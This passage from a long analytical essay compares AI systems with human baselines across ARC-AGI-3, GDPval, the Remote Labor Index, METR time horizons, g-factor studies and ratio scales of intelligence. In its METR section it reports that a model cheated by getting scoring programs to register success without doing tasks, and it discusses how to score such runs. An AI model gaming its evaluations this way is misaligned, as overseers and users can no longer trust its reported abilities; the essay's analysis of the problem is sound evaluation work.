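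Sceptics can answer the mathematical successes with an argument from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The foundation argued that today's reasoning models can automate work in any field where they already have enough knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. Human reasoning, the foundation says, is not tied to knowledge of a field in this way.

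Chollet's tests therefore use puzzles that are supposed to be new to everyone. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. Reasoning models began to solve the test only in late 2024, and a harder version followed in March 2025. The foundation came to suspect that companies had, deliberately or not, trained their models on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. One clue was that Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it what the numbers meant.

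ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. With no instructions or stated goal, the player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to do it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine everything the player has discovered so far. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and aimed for games that a person could finish within about 20 minutes. Most take only a few minutes. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI system that plays them, there are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for official testing and 55 private ones for a competition.

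An AI's score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 100%, where *h* is the human baseline number of actions and *a* is the number the AI took. If the baseline is 20, an AI that takes 40 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 60 gets 11%. Later levels count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the weights as triangular, so level six counts six times as much as level one. An AI with a perfect score on the first level of a six-level game and zero on the rest would then score 1/21 of the total, or just under 5%.

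The foundation set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People can solve every game, but the scoring rule guarantees that their average score is below 100%, because anyone who takes more actions than the median loses marks and anyone who takes fewer gains none. People who get stuck lose many more. News reports often say that "humans score 100%", which is therefore misleading. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official logs of the public games that the average human tester scored 48%, though OpenAI has an interest in a low figure.

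### From under 1% to 62.7%, or 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of the leading AI systems scored 0.50%. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. In the 160 recorded attempts it covers, the models sometimes dropped correct ideas or held on to wrong ones. Often a model understood what a single action did but still misunderstood the game as a whole.

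Then, on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also scored 99.9% on the same games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately simple and is the same for every company's model. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a company built for its own model. For Astra, these features carry its private reasoning over from one move to the next and condense a long session into a summary when it grows too large.

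OpenAI had complained about the plain approach in July. Its engineers investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Some of the failure that observers had attributed to poor learning was therefore caused by the harness discarding the model's reasoning and earlier messages.

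Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, implying that the whole difference came from a single generation of models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected its earlier coverage, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a huge gain. TNW also noted that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness. For these games, remembering earlier thoughts mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

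Some researchers dismissed the higher score for this reason. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings that Astra's records depend on heavy optimization of its prompts. That criticism looks too strong for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize says the adapter preserves and condenses the model's own reasoning and doesn't supply hints about the games. But a harness can do some of the reasoning in a model's place. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one already known game with a custom harness, when no leading model could reach 1% on the official test. ARC Prize barred such harnesses from its leaderboard at launch because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the programmer's.

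A newer result from November doesn't change this picture, though it shows how much the test conditions matter. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports an official score of 16.53 on the hidden competition games, where a system must run offline on one graphics chip and finish within nine hours. Astra's runs had no such limits and cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

### What the rise does to the argument

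Astra's result removes the best evidence that machines fail to meet Chollet's definition of intelligence, though it doesn't refute the definition itself. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need many more actions than people do. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says Astra surpassed human parity on this measure. Even Astra's 62.7% score in the Standard harness is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, although that estimate comes from a different set of games.

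Defenders of the argument can still say that counting actions measures only one kind of efficiency. The score doesn't include how much a system thinks between moves or how much training it had beforehand. Cost gives a rough idea of what the score leaves out. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. But prices fall quickly, and few people would call an expert unintelligent for being slow and expensive.

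A better defence is that the games are small and tidy, with rules that never change at random and a definite way to win. ARC Prize gives this as its reason for not calling Astra AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI either. It describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, so it makes a harder test whenever AI passes the last one. This is a sensible way to run a series of tests but a weak basis for saying that AI falls short, because there will always be another test, and nobody knows the result until AI has taken it.

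The early scores may also have measured something other than learning. People see the games as coloured pictures, while the models receive each frame as text, so the comparison lacks the equal test conditions that Burnell and colleagues would require. The full title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* states that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had intended reasoning to be the difficult part. If perception was the main obstacle, a score below 1% was not good evidence that the models couldn't learn.

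### A test without a human yardstick

Hector Zenil, whose absolute standard for superintelligence no human meets, objects to ARC for a different reason. He told Nautilus that it requires a machine to behave as a human would, which isn't necessarily intelligent. His team's test, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, is based on the mathematical theory of randomness, and its central idea is compression. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 has a short description, "the square numbers", and whoever finds it can predict the next term. A truly random sequence has no description shorter than itself, so nobody can predict it. Zenil regards the whole history of science as this kind of compression. For example, a small model of the planets' orbits replaces long tables of their positions.

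The team tested leading language models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on abstracting a model from data, solving inverse problems (working back from a result to what produced it), and predicting and generating short sequences. Some newer versions did worse than older ones. Zenil concluded that developers tune their models for tests built around human abilities, so the models look more intelligent without becoming so.

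The decline is a reason not to assume that each new model is better at everything. Zenil's explanation is only one possibility, though, since developers might have sacrificed these abilities to make models cheaper or better at conversation. His test also provides little evidence about whether AI falls short of people, because it measures the distance from a flawless ideal, and Zenil himself said that humans "aren't very good with logic or arithmetic". He also told Nautilus that, to his surprise, the results had moved him closer to researchers who think pattern matching and more data may be enough for general intelligence.

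### Whether engineering can fill the gaps

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which shares an author with the ten-domain definition, argues that AI will soon have most of the abilities GPT-5 lacked under that definition. For each domain where GPT-5 lost points, the paper considers how large an advance is needed: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift like the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It concludes that ordinary engineering will probably be enough for everything except long-term memory storage.

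There is a good case that some of the gaps can be closed. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text, which suggests that their main difficulty was with perception, not reasoning. GPT-5 gave invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, so the problem can be at least partly solved. The case is weakest for intuitive physics. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, and the case rests only on an expectation that general progress will help.

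They expect memory storage to require a standard breakthrough, perhaps a way for a model to keep adjusting itself after training. Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Since the other nine domains can contribute at most 90%, such a model would have to earn more than half the marks for memory storage. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

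Hendrycks and colleagues reject the further claim that tools have already filled the gap by letting a model save notes to a file, search its old conversations, or hold a whole library of code in view while it works. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Keeping everything in view is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't scale to a task that builds up weeks of context. They also argue that retrieving facts from a database is no substitute for learning from experience.

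The dispute is partly about whether a tool counts as part of the mind. People rely on notebooks and calendars without being thought less intelligent. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, so a good external memory would earn full credit. But a person who writes things down also changes with experience. After a year in a job, an accountant has a feel for which figures look wrong that she couldn't pass on to her successor in notes.

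Astra's results partly support the engineers. Better memory software raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9% with no change to the model. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools as it played. For a maze with guards, it built a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for tracking moving patrols. ARC Prize noted that its human testers had no such help. Building these tools is a kind of learning, and the model did it without a programmer's guidance. But people can finish most of these games in a few minutes, and Astra did not retain what it learned about a game after the game ended. As the consultancy Forrester put it in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, "the learning dies with the run". A stronger test of the engineers' reply would be to leave one system in a real job for several months, with any notes and tools it chooses to use, and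 check whether it needs less correction at the end than a new copy.

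## Why the same systems receive opposite verdicts

Researchers can test a system without leaving it in a real job for months by giving it pieces of paid work and comparing the results with a professional's. Two large tests of this kind, both released in autumn 2025, produced nearly opposite results for the same model. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of tasks in OpenAI's GDPval (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*), but it succeeded on 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

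Both figures can be right, because a claim that AI matches people depends on which people, which tasks, what help each side gets and how often the AI must succeed. Aguilera Briones recalls the argument in 2023 over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

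### Two tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) aims to cover the work that matters most to the American economy. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output, chosen because they pay large total wages and people do them mainly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical-equipment manufacturer must prepare a customer's price quote as a spreadsheet. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

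For 220 of these tasks, experts from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took over an hour. Some clues to the source remained, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders judged at least as good as the human's 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

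Newer models have ratings on a third-party version of the test. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a score of 1861 for Claude Opus 5, but that number only ranks the model against other models. Brand and Burnham explained that the version they looked at leaves out the human work, so nobody can convert its ratings into a win rate against experts.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork, added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240. Each project includes the brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the work the freelancer delivered. One project is a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. Another is a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover that the client supplied. The projects took 28.9 hours on average, but half took less than 11.5.

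Judges on the Remote Labor Index decide whether the AI's work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best system scored 2.5% at launch. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. One of the senior researchers behind the index was Alexandr Wang, who announced a year later that superintelligence was arriving.

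Later results count against one reason Brand and Burnham gave for the gap between the two tests, which is that the freelance projects took people about four times as long. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, models passed the long ones at least as often as the short ones.

The kind of work probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a message, which language models are good at producing. Most of the freelance projects end in visual or audio work, because Mazeika and colleagues needed work that judges could inspect in a web browser. That requirement excluded back-end programming, which AI does unusually well. They also excluded projects that involve dealing with other people, and including those might have lowered the scores further. Their 240 mostly audiovisual projects were therefore too narrow a sample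 to support their 2025 conclusion that most valuable remote work was "far beyond" AI. GDPval has the opposite bias, towards research and writing.

The verdict also depends on what the judges are asked. A grader on GDPval compares the AI's report with an expert's and can prefer the AI's even though both are mediocre. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper that reuses GDPval's expert work, notes that such a comparison measures relative quality and that the expert's version may contain errors. A client who has paid for a ring design wants one that a jeweller can make. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs were crude and the Center for AI Safety rated it unprofessional. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

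Experts don't always agree about quality either. On GDPval, two graders reached the same verdict 71% of the time. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations for the Remote Labor Index, reports 94.4% agreement, but its judges reject nearly every project, so high agreement is to be expected. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did.

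### Whose help, and which expert

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from testing the AI under better conditions. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, models had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. Because Fable 5 costs more to run, its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. These conditions don't explain the whole rise, since Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software.

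GDPval also favors AI by including all the information the model needs in the request. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a particular figure, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. People routinely have to work out missing context in their jobs, and they often do it by asking a colleague.

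The largest difference comes from deciding whether to count the time people spend checking. GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than experts did. Now suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole job again if the model's version is worse than a human's. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review its work, *w* the chance that the work is good enough, and *H* the expert's time for the job. Patwardhan and colleagues put *H* at 404 minutes, *R* at 109 minutes and *w* at 39%. The model's own time is between four and five minutes, so the total is about 360 minutes. That makes the expert with GPT-5 only 1.12 times as fast as the expert alone.

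Two people with the same data can report that GPT-5 is 90 times faster than an expert or that it saves about 11% of the expert's time. The smaller figure is too pessimistic, because a sensible expert would repair a decent draft instead of starting again. When other graders looked at GPT-5's losing entries, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, for instance because of a wrong diagnosis. The formula leaves out the harm such a mistake would do.

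Both tests compare AI on each task with somebody who does that kind of work for a living, not with one person who does every task. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the ten-domain AGI score describes a single well-educated adult, while their index measures AI against an economy full of specialists. An animator who also had to design rings, draw floor plans and arrange songs would fail most of the 240 projects. Nobody has published a score for one freelancer attempting all of them, but it could easily be below Fable 5's 15.8%. If so, Fable 5 is better across the full set of projects than any one freelancer, though far worse than freelancers as a group.

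### How often the AI must succeed

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, turns reliability into a length of time. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. They usually fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

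Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *k* describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks lengthen. The model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can keep working. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in minutes.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. An enthusiast can say the model handles half a day of skilled work, and a sceptic can say it can't reliably do a half-hour job. If the same curve held further out, a manager who insisted on 95% success could assign only tasks of about two minutes, although that estimate deserves little weight because it is so far from the middle of the data.

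An acceptable success rate depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can spot it. A mathematician needs only one valid proof of a theorem, and a computer can check each attempt. In payroll, getting only half the payslips right would be unacceptable. This may explain why mathematicians and programmers tend to be more impressed by AI than people whose work can't be checked quickly.

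How evaluators score cheating can matter even more than the success rate. A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to register a success without doing the task as intended. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR doesn't regard any of the three as robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success rewards the model for something no employer would want.

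Time horizons also depend on the assumption that work which takes people longer is harder for AI. That is roughly true of programming, but not of the work in the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis and found that the curve fitted badly. Skilled professionals can transcribe music quickly, but the models still fail at it, while current AI finishes some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A five-hour horizon in software is therefore little guide to how well AI can do an architect's work.

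### Whether one number can rank people and machines

Psychologists have a well-tested way to summarize a person's abilities across many kinds of tasks. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains the pattern.

To extract *g*, a researcher gives many people the same set of tests and puts all the scores on a common scale. The next step is to calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. One common method, principal component analysis, then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, that sum captures a share of

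(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

of the variation. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.4 give 46%. Real sets of human tests typically give 40% to 60%. People's *g* scores also predict their education, health and performance at work, which is the main reason psychologists take the factor seriously. They still dispute what it is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, but the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests happened to share some of them.

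Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor in language models, treating the models as test-takers and well-known AI benchmarks as the tests. The data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five benchmarks in the main set: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor explained 90% of the variation between those 19 models, far more than a single factor explains in people.

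Much of that strength comes from progress over time. New models beat old ones at nearly everything, so any collection that spans several years will show a strong general factor. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share of variation the factor explained fell to 77%. He also compared models released close together. The factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. He attributes this drop to specialization, as companies stopped building models in the same way and began to build them for reasoning or programming.

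Each of those two periods contains only seven models. The later models also scored much higher on average. When every model does well on a test, the remaining differences are small and noisy, which weakens correlations whether or not the models have specialized. Krakauer describes many of his results as provisional.

Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks correlated negatively after he subtracted the general factor, and he interprets this as models gaining one ability at the expense of another. Some of the negative correlation comes from the calculation itself, because subtracting each model's overall level from its scores must leave some remainders above zero and some below. With five tests that count about equally, the average correlation between the remainders should be about −0.25 even without a trade-off, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The individual pairs are more informative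 than the average. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

Even if models have a strong general factor, it would rank them only against each other, just as *g* ranks people against people. To put both on one scale, the tests would have to measure the same thing in both, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. People in a psychological study are a sample of one species, whereas companies design each model to outscore the last, train models on overlapping collections of text, and tune them to do well on benchmarks the companies already know. Ilić and Gignac, whose study of 591 models Krakauer cites, found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation, but they concluded that it showed achievement rather than intelligence.

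Giving IQ tests to AI raises the same difficulty. An IQ score ranks a person against other people. Test-makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so someone who scores 130 has done better than about 98% of the population. A model that gets as many answers right also scores 130, but the score is useful because of the other abilities that accompany it in people. Someone with an IQ of 130 can almost certainly remember tomorrow what a colleague explained today, so testers don't check. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that almost never occurs in healthy adults. Vocabulary tests have a similar problem. They are informative about how well people learn because people pick up words from those around them, and fast learners end up with large vocabularies. A model that has processed much of the internet would have a large vocabulary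 even if it learned slowly.

The format of the questions also matters. Models scored higher on Raven's matrices when the puzzles were presented as text than as images, so at least one score reflected something besides reasoning. A model's IQ score shows how it did on that test but is a poor guide to what else it can do.

### The case against "human-level"

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" doesn't define anything. People differ in upbringing, education and the tools they use, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine the scores, and no fixed allowance of time or computing power. He adds that even a standard human wouldn't be general in any formal sense. Humans fail at large-scale arithmetic, which any computer can do easily, and they understand conversation because they grew up in the world it is about.

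His alternative is to state the conditions every time. Let *μ* be a mix of tasks, *B* a budget of time, data and computing power, and Π the score that a system *A* earns on a task *τ*. Its generality is then the average score over that mix:

G(*A*) = E[Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*)], with tasks *τ* drawn from *μ*

The same system gets a different result when *μ*, the mix of tasks, changes. If we treat GPT-5.2's scores of 71% and 2.5% as its success rates on office work and multimedia work, it would average about 64% in a company where nine tasks in ten are office work and the rest are multimedia work, and about 9% in a design studio with the proportions reversed. Majumdar would say that both averages are correct, and that an average is meaningless without its task mix.

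He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing one task in a hundred moves the average by at most 0.01, but that can still move a system from just above the threshold to just below it. The same would be true of people if anyone certified them as generally intelligent. The result is a good reason to publish scores without the label, but it gives no reason to think the abilities are fragile.

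Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI research should stop treating generality as its goal. Yann LeCun, a co-author, is one of the best-known critics of the idea that language models will lead to human-level AI. They argue that evolution specialized people for survival, and that people think their intelligence is general only because they can't see what it lacks. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Because ordinary computers beat him easily, they consider him good at chess only by human standards.

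Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

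That answer is right about possible problems, but most of those interest nobody. The Carlsen example also confuses how skilled someone is with how broad their abilities are. A person who can learn chess, nursing and Portuguese to a decent standard has a broad range of abilities even if a machine outdoes her at each. When people call human intelligence general, they usually mean this range.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a better goal. By this they mean AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, much as Chollet would. This improves on a checklist because developers can't prepare for a task that nobody has set yet. But the new definition keeps most of the old problems. Someone still has to decide which tasks are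 important, and "exceed people", like "human-level", requires a human to compare with.

### What a fixed human baseline can settle

Majumdar's argument refutes the idea that "human-level" is a property of a system in itself, but it doesn't apply to a comparison that specifies the people, the tasks, the tools and the required success rate. It is either true or false that Fable 5 does 15.8% of these freelance projects as well as the professionals who were paid for them, and the same goes for the claim that this share rose more than sixfold in under a year. The projects and the freelancers' work stayed the same, so the rise can't come from a change in the human standard, although some of it came from better software around the models. ARC Prize likewise had to watch people play its games before it could show that Astra needed fewer actions than they did on most levels.

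Results like these can also refute sweeping claims. Some projects pass, which contradicts the claim that AI can't do commissioned creative work, but 84% fail, which contradicts the claim that it can already do remote jobs. The results are weaker evidence about whole occupations. Epoch AI argued in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that using benchmarks to predict automation is like searching under a streetlight, because researchers test the parts of a job that are easy to test.

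On some tasks, the choice of human baseline hardly matters. Computers beat the median adult, the club player and the world champion at chess. In late 2026, any competent adult is still better than a language model at learning a job over several months. People reach opposite verdicts about the many cases in between, where AI beats some people at some tasks under some conditions. There could be fewer of these cases in the future. A system that beat every specialist at every task, with the same tools and high reliability, would be superhuman under any of these definitions, and the vagueness of "human-level" would no longer be a reason to deny it.

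A human baseline wouldn't show how far ahead such a system was. GDPval's win rate stops at 100%, whether the AI's work is slightly better than the experts' or beyond anything they could have produced. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that testers could then replace the human work with a stronger model's. The test would still show which AI was better, but it would no longer compare AI with people.

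## What "100 times smarter" could mean

A test can show that a system outperforms people, but calling it 100 times smarter also requires a scale that measures intelligence as an amount, like length or weight.

### Why a multiple needs a true zero

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurements by the comparisons they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so finishing first in a race rather than tenth doesn't mean running ten times as fast. An interval scale also has equal steps, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

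A ratio scale has a true zero, the point where there is none of the quantity being measured. Length has one, so a rope that is 100 times as long as another in metres is also 100 times as long in feet. A simple way to check any multiple is to see whether it stays the same when the units change.

IQ can't measure how many times smarter one system is than another, because test-makers fit the scores to a bell curve whose average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. The IQ of 10,000 that Son forecast in 2017 is 100 times the average and lies 660 standard deviations above it. On a scale with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same machine would score 66,500, or 133 times the average. If the average were set at zero, the multiple would be undefined.

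IQ scores only rank people against each other, so they stop being meaningful long before 10,000. On a bell curve, a score of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above average, and only about one person in 76 billion would reach it. That is roughly nine times the number of people alive, and the top scorer among 8 billion people would score about 195. Even the 200 that Futurism gave the most intelligent person in the world is therefore an extrapolation. Only one person in a number more than 94,000 digits long would reach 10,000, and no performance on any test corresponds to that score.

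The word "quotient" in IQ comes from an older scoring method, in which testers divided a child's mental age by her actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120, and one with an IQ of 10,000 would have to do as well as a typical 1,000-year-old. Test-makers gave up the method partly because performance on the tests stops improving with age in adulthood.

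### A formula with a zero and a ceiling

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that does have a true zero. The Legg-Hutter score averages an agent's success over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every computable environment *μ*

Here *π* is the agent, meaning the rule it uses to choose its actions. An environment *μ* is a program, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a simulated office, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one whose shortest program is 3 bits long has a weight of 1/8, and one at 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

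An agent that never earned any reward would score zero, so it makes sense to ask how many times as high one score is as another. But the programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning of another, and with such a code the weights can't add up to more than 1. No agent can therefore score above 1, or score 100 times as high as an agent that scores more than 0.01. If an average adult scored 0.2, no agent could be more than five times as intelligent by this measure.

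Nobody knows what an average adult would score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program and so nobody can compute the sum. A person might conceivably score below 0.01. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. If an environment takes ten more bits to describe in another language, its weight falls to about a thousandth of what it was. Changing the language can therefore bring the scores of two agents with different strengths much closer together, or even reverse their order, so the ratio between the scores depends on the language too.

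The score may also measure something other than what most people mean by intelligence. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argued that modern AI was already smarter than any human when averaged across all possible problems. He reasoned that one person can learn only a few fields, while a machine could combine programs for translation, games and much else. This result, which he admitted was "somewhat controversial", follows from counting every computable problem, including the vast majority that interest nobody. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the score only as theoretical support for the idea that intelligence is a continuum. It suggests that one could restrict the score to tasks of present and future human interest. That would make the score more relevant, but success on those tasks would still have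 a maximum.

More practical indexes have similar limits. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) rates systems on ten abilities, such as planning and memory. It scores each ability from 0 to 1 by how far a system's raw result falls between a lower and an upper anchor. Results below the lower anchor score 0, and results above the upper anchor score 1. If the anchors were 20 and 80, a raw result of 50 would score 0.5, while 80 and 8,000 would both score 1. The lower anchor can be a well-tuned language model, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that a system has no ability.

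### Speed, copies and the odds of winning

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three forms that superhuman intelligence could take. Yampolskiy summarizes them this way: speed superintelligence is like a faster human, collective superintelligence is like a group of humans, and quality superintelligence does what humans can't. A hundredfold advantage in speed or numbers has a definite meaning because time and headcount both have true zeros.

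A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person does a year's thinking in 3.65 days. While its supervisor sleeps for eight hours, it does 33 days' worth. On some tasks AI is already about this fast or faster. GPT-5 finished office tasks about 90 times as fast as experts did, and Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can read several books within seconds. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs nearly seven hours for a book of 100,000 words, so a model that takes 2.4 seconds reads 10,000 times as fast. Models have arguably reached Son's number in reading speed, but that doesn't make them 10,000 times smarter.

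Faster thinking also leaves the rest of a job as slow as before. If a tenth of a research project consists of waiting for cells to grow, and a machine does everything else 100 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

A hundred copies of a system can put in 100 times as many hours of work, but how much more they achieve depends on the task. If one attempt at a hard problem succeeds 1% of the time, a hundred independent attempts will produce at least one success about 63% of the time. Identical copies may all make the same mistake, however, and then the other 99 add nothing. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can duplicate a system's memory along with its code, so a hundred copies can all start with the experience of one, while a hundred people would each need years of training.

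Gains from speed and numbers multiply. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes superintelligent systems that run hundreds of times faster than people and form groups much larger and more effective than human ones. He thinks they could replace companies and nations. Even if no system could think of anything a human expert couldn't, a thousand expert-level systems running at 100 times human speed would do 100,000 years of expert work in one calendar year.

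Quality has no such unit. If people can't do something at all, we can't say how many times better a machine does it. Yampolskiy's examples include estimating someone's age, sex and smoking status from an image of the retina, which narrow AI could already do in 2020. Great speed can look like quality from outside, though. A problem that needs 500 years of one person's thought is beyond any individual, but a system 100 times as fast could solve it in five years.

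Contests offer another way to put a number on superiority. Chess players have Elo ratings, and if two players' ratings differ by *D* points, the stronger one can expect to score

10^(*D*/400)

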